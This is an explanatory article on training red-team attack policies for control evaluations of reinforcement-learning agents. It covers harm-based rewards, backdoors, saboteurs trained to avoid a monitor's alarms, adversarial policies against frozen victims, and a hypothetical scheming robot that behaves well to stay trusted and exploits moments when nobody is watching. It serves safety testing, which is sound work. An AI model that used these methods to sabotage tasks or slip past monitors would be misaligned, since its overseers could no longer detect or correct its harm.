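# Building red-team attack policies for control evaluations of reinforcement-learning agents

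## Why does testing a reinforcement-learning agent need a different kind of red team?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. RL has produced programs that play Go and chess better than any person, and engineers now routinely use it to teach legged robots to walk. When an agent does work where failure could cost money or injure someone, the people who run it want to know how bad things could get. One way to find out is a control evaluation, which tests how much harm an agent could do under given safeguards if it were trying to cause harm, so it needs an agent that tries. A language model can often play that part on request, but most RL agents can't because they have no way to take requests.

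### A warehouse robot as a decision process

A robot might carry parcels from a conveyor belt to the loading bays of a warehouse. Several times a second, it receives an observation made up of a camera image, its own position, the battery level, and the label on the parcel it holds. It then takes an action, such as setting its wheel speeds or opening its gripper. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action from what it has observed. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation as numbers and outputs numbers for the action.

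The reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and training aims to maximise the total. Suppose the engineers give +1 for a parcel in the right bay, −0.01 for every time step and −5 for a collision. A delivery that takes 20 steps then earns 0.8 and one that takes 40 steps earns 0.6, so training favours the shorter route. These rewards don't cover fragile parcels, so if the engineers want the robot to handle glass gently, they have to add a penalty for breaking it.

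The standard mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (everything about the warehouse at one moment that bears on what happens next), a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever route the warehouse took to get there. Training searches for a policy π with a high expected total

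J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A real robot never observes the whole state. It can't see behind a shelf, for example, and it may not be able to tell whether a supervisor is watching the camera feed. In this partially observed case, a good policy has to use the history of observations, not just the latest one. A robot that can tell when someone is watching also has more options for attack than one that can't.

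### Why the test assumes hostility

Counting the robot's accidents over ten thousand deliveries is a good way to measure clumsiness but a poor way to detect scheming. A scheming agent behaves well in order to be trusted while pursuing an aim its overseers would reject, so a scheming robot and an honest one could both produce ten thousand clean deliveries. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a closely related problem called deceptive alignment, in which a model can tell training from testing and uses the difference to comply selectively. The agenda concludes that evaluation of such a model is unreliable.

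A control evaluation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing the agent's intentions. The red team, the evaluators who play the attacker, replaces the normal agent with an attack policy, which is any policy they choose in order to cause harm. The safeguards stay as they would be in real use, including any monitor, a person or program that watches the agent and can raise an alarm. The evaluators then measure the damage. If even a determined attacker does little damage, the warehouse can use the robot without first determining the robot's goals.

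### What a written instruction does, and why it fails here

With a language model, the red team can write its attack policy as a one-paragraph prompt telling the model to do its assigned job while introducing a fault that the reviewer will miss. The prompt sets the aim and draws on skills the model has already learned from training text, which contains many examples of fraud, sabotage and plausible excuses. AISI lists adversarial prompting first among the ways to construct a deliberately misaligned model. The others are activation steering (pushing the network's internal activity in a chosen direction), reinforcement learning, data poisoning and adversarial environments.

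The warehouse robot's policy takes in pixels and positions and has no text input. Real controllers often take even simpler inputs. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. A control policy sets target joint positions 50 times a second, and a simple feedback loop, running 200 times a second, calculates the motor torques from these targets and the measured joint angles and velocities. The walking policy in Hugging Face's *nanoG1* runs on the same type of robot and has to follow a commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Its developer trained it by RL alone, without human demonstrations, in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor.

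If someone uses those three numbers to walk the robot off a loading dock, the attacker is whoever sends the command, and the walking policy is doing its job. A control evaluation needs to cover what could happen if the walking policy itself were hostile. For instance, it might keep its balance everywhere except beside a person on a ladder, and no setting of speed and turning rate can specify that behavior.

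Adding a text input to the network would not help much either. Training never linked words to actions, so the input would act as noise. A prompt also relies on skills the agent already has, and this robot has practised delivering parcels but never losing them in a way that passes for a sensor fault. The red team therefore has to train the robot to carry out the attack, and the result depends on how well that training went. A low harm figure may mean that the safeguards are good or that the red team trained a poor attacker.

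### Which agents this concerns in 2026

Three groups of agents fit the description. Game players, such as Go programs, take in a board position and output a move. Low-level robot controllers turn joint readings into joint commands. Planners use a learned world model, a network trained to predict what will follow from an action, to try out sequences of actions before taking one. The best-known planner of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which played Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. With a planner, the red team can also keep the world model as it is and change only the quantity that the planner maximises, though they still have to state that quantity as a number.

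Most industrial robots belong to none of these groups. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the large majority of those in use follow scripts or have a human operator.

Robots run by language-capable models are also at least partly outside the problem, and there are more of them than a year ago. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest robot system, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a worded instruction to movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid with this system sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can do some of this too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models on a simulated G1 with goals in ordinary English,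 such as carrying a box from a table to a shelf. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A red team could replace the goal with a hostile one and run the same test again.

The model might refuse an unsafe order, and Google DeepMind has published a test of this called ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of orders that disguise unsafe requests to a robot. Infobae puts the current system's resistance to them at 99.5%, against 82% for an earlier model, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both pairs of figures suggest that the current system is good at resisting outsiders who try to trick the robot. They are much weaker evidence about a robot with a hostile aim of its own, which would have no reason to refuse itself, so a control evaluation would need a version of the model that goes along with the attack.

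Most of these robots have layers, and a prompt reaches only some of them. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a model that talks with people, plans the task and then hands the movements to a lower-level model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that a separate controller kept the benchmark's robot balanced. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) let several language models drive robot bodies at different levels, from raw motor torques without such help up to steering commands for a pretrained policy. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor by controlling it directly or by writing a controller program for it.

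Speed is a large part of the problem. Direct real-time control of the legged robots would take roughly 83 decisions a second, and Berman and colleagues measured between 0.2 and 0.4 from the language models. A walking policy that runs at 50 steps a second would take roughly 125 to 250 actions between one decision of the language model and the next. If that policy were hostile, a prompted attack on the language model above it would not show what the policy could do between those decisions. One of their navigation tasks comes close to this situation, but with the language model defending. The robot patrols four points while the experimenters silently corrupt its commands, and the language model has to notice and compensate.

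Roboticists disagree about how long the division will last. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks a single large model could come to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything, since it reacts slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case the connection drops. It seems plausible that a single model will fairly soon do both jobs for an arm bolted to a bench, where a pause does no harm. Robots that can fall over seem likely to keep using small, fast policies without a text input for a while.

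### Three ways to build the attacker

Since the red team has no prompt to write, it has three main ways to produce an attack policy. It can replace the agent's normal reward function with a harm function, the red team's numerical measure of damage. It can plant a backdoor by training the agent to behave normally until some trigger appears and to misbehave from then on. Or it can train the attacker with the monitor present, reducing its reward whenever it raises an alarm, so that training favours attacks that raise none.

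Red teams can combine these approaches, but none is fully worked out. For example, AISI lists as an open question whether someone can write or train a policy that starts misbehaving only after a set number of steps or a set amount of reward, to imitate deception over a long period.

### What the harm figure has to stand in for

Whichever route the red team takes, it ends up with a number, and the use of that number depends on how it relates to two others that nobody has measured. Let h(s, a) be the harm function, and let H(π) be the expected total harm when policy π runs for a fixed period, say a week, with the safeguards in place:

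H(π) = E[ h(s₀, a₀) + h(s₁, a₁) + … ].

The safeguards count as part of the environment here. If the monitor shuts the robot down on Tuesday, the robot can add nothing to the sum by its actions on Wednesday. The three quantities are then:

- H*, the worst case: the greatest H(π) that any policy with the agent's observations and actions could reach.
- H_red, the harm that the red team's attack policy achieves.
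- H_s, the harm that a scheming agent would do in the same position.

H* is the maximum over a set of policies that includes both the attack policy and the scheming agent's policy, so H_red ≤ H* and H_s ≤ H*. The definitions do not determine which of H_red and H_s is larger.

Suppose the worst case is 100 ruined parcels a week and the red team ruins 40. A scheming robot might ruin 5, because it cares more about staying trusted than about parcels, or it might ruin 70, using a trick the red team never found in training. Both numbers fit the inequalities. An estimate is conservative when it is at least as high as the harm it stands in for, which here means H_red ≥ H_s. So 40 is conservative if the robot would ruin 5, but 30 parcels too low if it would ruin 70. The red team would measure 40 in both cases, so its result can't show whether the estimate is conservative.

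H_s is guaranteed to be no higher than H_red only when the attack policy reaches the worst case, so that H_red = H*. Otherwise, the most the red team can have missed is H* − H_red, which is 60 parcels in the example. Calculating this limit requires knowing H*, and a real warehouse has too many possible policies for anyone to check them all.

Even the two inequalities hold only if the scheming agent and the attack policy have the same observations, actions and environment, which is hard to arrange. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse picking robot in a simulation that assumed workers always walk to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, and this small mismatch had a large effect on how the company's algorithms performed. Those algorithms were designed to do the job rather than to attack, but an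 attack policy trained in that simulation would have carried the same mistake about people, so its H_red would not have described the real warehouse.

The other two conditions can lapse after the test. If the owner later connects the robot to the staff rota, it can observe when the night shift is short-staffed. If an update raises its top speed, it can take actions that the red team couldn't. The old H* was a maximum over a smaller set of policies, so a scheming robot with these new observations or actions could exceed it.

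## How can an evaluator ask for sabotage through a reward instead of a prompt?

The most direct way to turn the warehouse robot into an attacker is to train it again with an ordinary RL algorithm and the harm function h(s, a) as its reward. The result is a saboteur, an attack policy that has learned to do damage from inside the agent's own role, with the robot's cameras, wheels and gripper and nothing else. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

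J_h(π) = E[ h(s₀, a₀) + γh(s₁, a₁) + γ²h(s₂, a₂) + … ].

This is the objective of normal training with h in place of R. It differs from H(π), the total harm that the evaluation reports, because of the discount factor γ. Most RL algorithms learn more stably with γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, damage 500 steps after the action that caused it counts for less than 1% of its value (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). For a robot that acts five times a second, 500 steps is 100 seconds, so this saboteur has almost no reason to loosen a shelf bolt that will give way in an hour. With γ = 0.9999, damage after 500 steps would count for 95% of its value, but learning usually gets slower and noisier because each action gets credit or blame for far more of what follows.

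### What counts as harm

The easiest harm function to write is the robot's normal reward, R, with the sign flipped: h = −R. The normal reward subtracts 5 for a collision, so the flipped version adds 5 and the saboteur learns to ram things. The flipped version gives nothing for harms that the engineers left out of R, such as broken glass.

The evaluator could instead give a reward of 1 for each broken parcel. The robot would then learn to drop and crush parcels, but probably not to block the fire exit. Leaving a roll cage in front of the exit earns nothing and uses up time in which the robot could have broken something. RL strengthens actions that bring more reward than expected, so a robot that blocks the exit by chance early in training will gradually stop doing so. The evaluator might then accurately measure 40 broken parcels a week and still badly underestimate how dangerous the robot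 is.

Adding a term for the exit helps, but the evaluator then has to decide what to reward and how much. A blocked exit only hurts people if there is a fire, and the simulator may never include one, so the evaluator has to reward the blocked exit itself, say 0.1 for every minute. The weights then determine which attack the saboteur learns. If the robot can break a parcel every four minutes, breaking parcels earns 0.25 a minute, and a saboteur that can't do both at once will leave the exit clear. If blocking the exit earned 1 a minute, it would leave the parcels alone. It seems better to train a separate saboteur for each kind of harm and report the results separately, though this takes more training and still covers only the harms that somebody thought to list.

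*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of attack objective matters. Its simulated teams have a reward for doing the task and a separate safety cost, and the attacker interferes with some of the members. In a robot-hand task with three of six agents compromised, an attack that pushed actions as far from normal as possible caused a safety cost of 0, while an attack of the same strength that aimed at the safety cost caused 18.6. Task reward under the second attack was 623.5, slightly above the normal 618.7, so an evaluator who measured harm as lost reward would have recorded no harm.

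That team was trained with MAPPO-Lag, and the pattern doesn't hold for every team. For a team trained with another algorithm, MACPO, random noise raised the safety cost from 66.1 to 128.8, about as much as the aimed attack, which raised it to 122.6. A poorly chosen harm function can therefore miss anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the harm, depending on the system.

A flipped reward causes a different problem when the agent works with others. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) wanted to find weaknesses in cooperative agents by training partners to minimise the agents' reward. Such a partner can refuse to cooperate. In their small example game, one of the partner's moves gives both players −1 whatever the other does. The partner always picks that move, so the agent under test has nothing to learn. They therefore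 allow only partners whose behaviour would be the best reply to at least one possible teammate, which rules that move out.

It is less clear that a control evaluation should rule out refusal. A robot that parks in a corner all day costs the warehouse money, and the red team should count it. But the owner would soon notice, and a red team that found only this attack would know little about what a competent saboteur could do. *ROTATE* (2025), which also trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, defines sabotage in a way that seems more useful here, as teammate behaviour that leads to states from which even the best possible partner would do badly. *ROTATE* uses this definition to keep sabotage out of training, but a red team could use it to reward damage that nobody can repair. A crushed parcel would then score high, while a parcel on the wrong shelf would score low because a colleague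 can move it.

### Reward at every step or only at the end

The evaluator can wait until the end of the week and give the saboteur a single number for all the damage. This makes harm easier to define, since someone only has to judge the outcome. But a robot that acts five times a second takes about three million actions in a week, and the algorithm has to work out from one number which of them mattered. Rewarding the saboteur for each parcel as it breaks makes learning much faster, but it requires a way to detect breakages and biases the saboteur towards damage that shows up quickly.

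One compromise is to estimate the step-by-step reward from the final outcome. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for attackers outside the team, which found out whether the other side had failed only at the end of a game. They trained a network to estimate a reward at each step so that the rewards over a whole game added up to the final result. With two attackers on one StarCraft II map, training converged after 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million with a traditional reward model. But the step rewards are only estimates, and the attacker will maximise any systematic error in them along with the harm.

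Another option is to add hints that can't change which policy is best. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CuDA2*, put "traitor" agents into a cooperative team and gave them −R as their reward. Learning was slow because the traitors had trouble connecting their own movements with the team's losses. Chen and colleagues then used a known technique called potential-based shaping. It gives every state a score Φ(s) and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an episode of K steps, the additions come to

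[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴷΦ(s_K) − Φ(s₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. If Φ is 0 in the final state, the total is −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. Every policy's score from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

In the warehouse, Φ could be nearness to the fire exit. The saboteur would gain a little reward as it approached the exit and lose it as it drove away. A plain bonus for being near the exit would be riskier, since the robot could learn to circle there without blocking anything. Chen and colleagues used a Φ that measures how unfamiliar the teammates' positions are, on the theory that a team plays worst in situations it has never encountered.

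### Which weights to start from

If the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start out random, the saboteur has no habits from its normal job that could rule out some kinds of attack. However, it also has to learn to drive and grip from scratch. Random movements already break some parcels, so the robot earns reward before it can steer, and training may settle on a clumsy attack that any competent robot could improve on.

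Starting from the deployed agent's weights keeps those skills. It also matches the threat most closely, since a scheming robot would be the deployed agent. But a well-trained policy hardly varies its actions, so it rarely does anything harmful by chance, and the evaluator has to add randomness. Many RL algorithms also train a value network to estimate how much reward is still to come. The deployed agent's value network estimates reward from deliveries, which can misdirect the saboteur's training until the network has learned the new reward. The obvious remedy is to keep the policy and reset the value network.

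The evaluator can also script the sabotage by hand (drive to the exit, put down the cage, leave), train the robot to imitate the script, and then continue training with RL. This is probably the best solution to the fire-exit problem, because RL starts from an attack that already earns reward, even if random actions were unlikely to find it. But the trained saboteur tends to stay close to the script, so the measured harm depends partly on which attack the engineer thought of.

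*Learning to Contest* (2026) suggests how much a fixed attacker can miss. It studies teams in which a member can defect and take more than its share. The audit tested each team against a defector that had learned the best response to it, and scored the defector's advantage, which drops to about 1 when there is little left to take. Teams that had trained only against a fixed defector still had openings that the learned defector could find, and they scored 1.8 to 2.2, compared with about 1.2 to 1.5 for teams that had trained against learning defectors.

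A red team with enough resources should try all three starting points and keep the most harmful saboteur. Each saboteur's harm is a lower bound on the worst case H*, so the highest is the most informative, as long as the evaluators measure it again on fresh runs to check that it wasn't highest by luck.

### One compromised member of a team

Most of the experimental evidence on trained saboteurs comes from video games. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took five StarCraft II units that had learned together to beat an equal enemy team, and trained one of them to minimise the team's reward. The other four kept their policies, so they were part of the fifth unit's environment, and an ordinary single-agent algorithm could train that unit.

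Lin and colleagues compared this saboteur with three ways of choosing bad actions that need no new training. The unit could act at random, take the action its own network rated lowest ("local worst"), or take the action that most reduced the estimated value for the whole team ("QMIX worst", named after the algorithm that had trained the team). They ran each method for 500 games.

| How the compromised unit chose its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
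|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| QMIX worst | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Local worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Trained to minimise team reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The RL attack cut the win rate from 99.8% to 0% and reward by 10.61 points, but random actions alone cut reward by 8.90 points, or 84% as much. Most of the harm seems to come from leaving the team one fighter short in an even match. The win rate is also so close to zero in every attacked case that it is of little use for distinguishing a good saboteur from a mediocre one.

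The behaviour differed more than the scores. Under the local-worst and QMIX-worst rules, the unit walked out of the enemy's sight and was still hiding when its team lost. The trained saboteur also hid, but once its team was nearly beaten, it walked up to the enemy and died, sometimes luring some teammates along.

The local-worst and QMIX-worst rules, which rely on value estimates from normal training, did only slightly better than chance. Lin and colleagues point out that the team's value network was trained on the assumption that every unit picks its best action, so its predictions are poor when one of them doesn't. This supports resetting the value network before training a saboteur from the deployed agent's weights.

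The *CuDA2* experiments avoid the missing-fighter effect by adding one, two or three traitors to a team of six or eight that still faces six or eight enemies. The traitors couldn't attack their teammates but could bump into them and break up their formation. Without traitors, the team of six won nearly every game. Traitors trained on the shaped reward lowered the win rate more than traitors that stood still, moved at random or were trained on −R alone. The advantage over −R alone was clearest with two or more traitors. Traitors trained on −R alone ran away, while those trained on the shaped reward collided with their teammates early on and then moved back and forth at the edge of their view.

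Both reward functions have the same best policy by the cancellation argument, so the extra damage must come from better training. An evaluator who had tried only −R would have reported less harm for the same team and definition of harm.

More recent studies have varied the number and kind of compromised agents. *BLAST* (2025) found that a single backdoored agent lowered the rewards of all its clean teammates while its attack was running. More traitors did more damage in *CuDA2*, and Zhu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the one-step rise in safety cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. In *Learning to Contest*, by contrast, a lone defector in a team of six gained the most, and with two or more the advantage fell to about 1 because less cooperation was left to exploit. The difference probably comes from the harm function. Several robots can do more damage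 than one, but a robot rewarded for taking more than its share does best when the others are honest.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) models a team containing a hidden group that sees the planned joint action and can replace its own part before the team acts. Sun and Wang prove that if the team's policy depends only on the current state and time step, some worst-case attack is deterministic and depends only on the state, the time step and the planned action. A red team could then use a plain network without memory without weakening the attack. The proof fails if the team reacts to earlier events, as it would if a monitor accumulated suspicion over time. In that case, a saboteur may need memory too.

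The StarCraft II teams in the studies by Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had stopped learning before the attack. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied a team that was still learning. Its members regularly average their estimates of future reward with their neighbours'. Figura and colleagues proved that if one member keeps sending its own estimates and ignores everyone else's, the whole network ends up maximising that member's objective. The proof assumes a single malicious member and linear estimates. Still, it suggests that testing a fleet of robots that share what they learn could miss the largest harm if the attacker's teammates have stopped learning.

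### Giving a planner a new reward

A planner may need no new training. It searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, so the red team can keep the world model and the search unchanged and score the predictions with h. A planner that could find the quickest route to bay 4 will then look for the quickest way to block the fire exit, using the deployed agent's full world model of the warehouse.

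This works only if the world model predicts the things that h depends on. MuZero's model is a difficult case because it learns an internal representation for predicting rewards, values and promising moves, and never predicts what the agent will see. If broken glass never affected the reward, the representation may contain no information about it. The red team would then at least have to train a new output for harm, and might have to retrain the model.

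The search also looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and planners often use a value network to estimate the reward after that. If the red team leaves the old value network in place, the planner will pursue harm for the first few seconds and deliveries after that. Without any value network, it will miss slow attacks. The world model may also be least accurate in the states a saboteur would seek out, because it was trained on normal work, which includes few blocked exits.

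Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared planners with retrained agents on a simulated humanoid, using 45 harmless reward functions for tasks such as jumping or raising the arms. TD3, a standard RL algorithm trained from scratch for each reward, averaged 249.7. MPPI, a planner, averaged 178.5, or 71% of that, even though it used the true simulator as its world model. It needed at least half an hour to plan ten seconds of movement. With a learned world model, MPPI did so poorly on every task that they left that version out of the main comparison. Diffuser, a planner that learns to generate whole trajectories, averaged 85.3 and took about five hours per episode. Planning is hard for a humanoid with 69 numbers to set at every step, so a planner might fall less far behind retraining on a wheeled robot.

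### Agents that accept any reward

The same humanoid study was mainly about a different kind of agent, called a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines this as an agent that learns from reward-free experience in one environment and can then produce a roughly optimal policy for a wide range of reward functions, with no further learning or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot RL. If the deployed agent is of this kind, the red team can simply give it a harmful reward function.

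The method uses the successor measure, M(s⁺ | s, a). This measures how often the agent will visit state s⁺ if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is the sum of M(s⁺ | s, a) · r(s⁺) over all states s⁺. The reward r appears only as a separate factor, so the agent can learn M first and receive r later.

M is far too large to store, so forward-backward representations approximate it with two learned vectors. F(s, a, z) describes where an action leads, B(s⁺) describes the state that the agent reaches, and z is a list of numbers that selects one of many policies. For a new reward, the evaluator computes

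z = average of r(s)·B(s) over a sample of states,

and the agent then favours the action with the largest product F(s, a, z)·z. To get a saboteur, the red team uses h as r. In this form h can depend only on the state, so any harm has to leave a mark there.

Meta Motivo, the model that Tirinzoni and colleagues built this way, learned partly from about 29 hours of recorded human movement. On the 45 rewards, it reached 61% of TD3's performance on average, and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. It took about 12 seconds to process a new reward and run the episode. Fifty people who watched clips judged the base version and TD3 about equally successful at the reward tasks, so some of the difference in score may be hard to see. But Meta Motivo senses only its own body and can't navigate or handle objects, so an evaluator couldn't use a reward to make it block a fire exit. It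 also does badly on movements unlike its recordings, such as movements on the ground.

Other models of this kind navigate and handle objects with mixed success. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds on nine simulated tasks in which an agent walks through mazes, moves cubes or solves puzzles. With the usual method of turning a reward into z, average success ranged from 13.0% to 40.8%. With their improved method, the best model reached 45.3%. For one model, they also trained a version that receives the goal directly instead of a reward, which succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the zero-shot version with the improved method. The difficulty of the tasks therefore seems to be a big reason for the low scores, at least when a single goal describes what to do.

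For a red team, the bigger worry is that harm is usually rare. The usual way to choose z is least squares, which minimizes the average squared error of the predicted rewards over a sample of states. Suppose the sample has 10,000 states, and the reward is 1 in the 10 where the exit is blocked and 0 in the rest. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.001, so least squares can produce a z that predicts almost no reward for a blocked exit. Tu and colleagues prove that the loss in performance is at most the largest reward error at any state, multiplied by a measure of how differently the resulting policy and the best one move through the environment. Predicting 0 everywhere makes that largest error 1, the full reward for a blocked exit.

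Their improved method starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z so that high-reward states stand out from the rest. It takes about a second and raised performance on 42 of the 45 humanoid rewards. In one maze task, they varied the number of learned features (the length of z). The success rate with least squares fell from 74.3% at 50 features to 9.2% at 500, while the improved method stayed between 79% and 88%. If the reward had been harmful, an evaluator using least squares at 500 features could easily have concluded that the agent was harmless when z was just a poor fit to the reward.

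The approach also assumes that someone can label a sample of states by how harmful they are. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that such labeling is impossible when the reward is a black box, such as direct feedback from a person. The agent then has to discover the reward by acting, which brings back some of the trial and error that the red team hoped to avoid. If the harm is a single situation, like a cage in front of the exit, an agent trained to reach any state on request is simpler to redirect. But *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such agents don't reliably handle rewards that no single goal state can express. A reward for breaking as many parcels as possible is one example.

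*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that behavioural foundation models adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail across environments. So if the owner rearranges the shelves, the red team may have to repeat the reward-free training before it can test the robot again.

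## What has been learned from training adversaries against fixed agents?

Most of what researchers know about training attackers by RL comes from two-player games in which one player's policy stays fixed while the other trains to make it fail. The fixed agent is called the victim, and the policy that learns to beat it by acting in the same environment is called an adversarial policy. Researchers tried this first on simulated humanoids and then on a Go program far stronger than any person. The adversaries beat both kinds of victim despite playing the games badly.

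### Freezing one player

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Let a be the adversary's action and b the victim's, so that the rules of the game are P(s′ | s, a, b). If both players are learning, the adversary has a moving target, because the best a depends on how the victim currently chooses b. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, removed this difficulty by freezing the victim. It then chooses b with fixed probabilities π_V(b | s), and averaging over them gives

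P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_V(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, and the reward is averaged over the victim's actions in the same way. The victim is now part of the adversary's environment. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with one player, so any standard RL algorithm can work on it.

Suppose the adversary in a sumo match kneels in the middle of the ring, and the victim responds by charging 80% of the time and holding back 20% of the time. If the victim falls with probability 0.9 when it charges and 0.1 when it holds back, it falls with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 overall. The adversary doesn't need to know any of these numbers. It kneels in some practice bouts, wins about three-quarters of them, and RL makes kneeling more likely. Someone who knew the exact physics of the ring but not the victim's policy couldn't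 calculate P_A, so the adversary has to learn by playing.

The step depends on the victim not learning. Gleave and colleagues think this is realistic, since engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. If the victim has a memory, the state s must include it. In three of the four games in their study, the victims had a memory that the adversary couldn't observe, so the adversary could only partially observe the state.

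The attacker can also alter the victim's observations instead of acting as another player in the environment. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that use a learned world model, describes an earlier method, PA-AD, in which the attacker's action is a small disturbance to the victim's observation. The victim is again fixed, and a standard RL algorithm trains the attacker using the victim's reward with the sign flipped.

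### The same step in a control evaluation

A control evaluation has this shape when the safeguards are frozen. Let m be their response to the robot's action (do nothing, raise an alarm, stop the robot), and let μ(m | s, a) be the fixed probability of each response. Then the attack policy faces

P_safe(s′ | s, a) = Σ_m μ(m | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, m),

which is again a single-agent problem. The harm total H(π) already relied on this step, since it counted the safeguards as part of the environment.

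The formula fits a software monitor with fixed weights well, but it fits a human supervisor less well. If the supervisor gets more suspicious over the week, the state can include that suspicion like any other memory. But if the supervisor rewrites the procedures after an incident, an attack policy trained against the old ones is out of date.

In these games, an outside adversary attacks the frozen agent under test, and researchers want to know how easily that agent fails. In a control evaluation, by contrast, the agent under test supplies the attack and the safeguards are frozen. Beating a Go program with an adversary therefore doesn't show how much harm the program could do if it were hostile. A red team can still learn from these experiments whether RL finds flaws in a fixed system that has passed ordinary testing, what resources the search requires, and how often it misses flaws that exist.

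The games are also zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues chose such games because even the best possible policy in a cooperative task may be easy to exploit. For example, the uncooperative partners that Lauffer and colleagues trained for a coin-collecting game called STORM collected no coins, and every victim scored zero, including those that did well with more reasonable partners.

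### Humanoids that win by falling over

The victims in *Adversarial Policies* were humanoids and four-legged "ants" in a physics simulator. Other researchers had trained them by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

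In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games, which suggests that the runner wasn't losing to the adversary just because it had never met an opponent on the ground. Gleave and colleagues then "masked" the runner by replacing what it observed of the blocker's position with a fixed value from a typical start of the game. The masked runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. It did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%, so the information had been useful in ordinary play. The adversary was evidently winning through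 what the runner observed, since it hardly obstructed the runner physically.

Adversaries did less well in the other games. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. When ants replaced the humanoids, the adversaries did poorly. Gleave and colleagues suspect that an adversary has more leverage when it controls more of the victim's observation. A humanoid victim receives 24 numbers describing the adversary's joint positions, while an ant receives 15. That may explain the difference, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

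Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But repeating the same attack on the retrained runner produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first one had against the original. It won in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over it. The retraining also made the runner worse against normal blockers. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer deal with them, and one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%.

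The most harmful blocker was useless at blocking, so an evaluator who tested the runner only against the most skilled blockers available would have recorded a worst result of 47%. This gives red teams a reason to train some saboteurs from random weights as well as some from the deployed agent's weights.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

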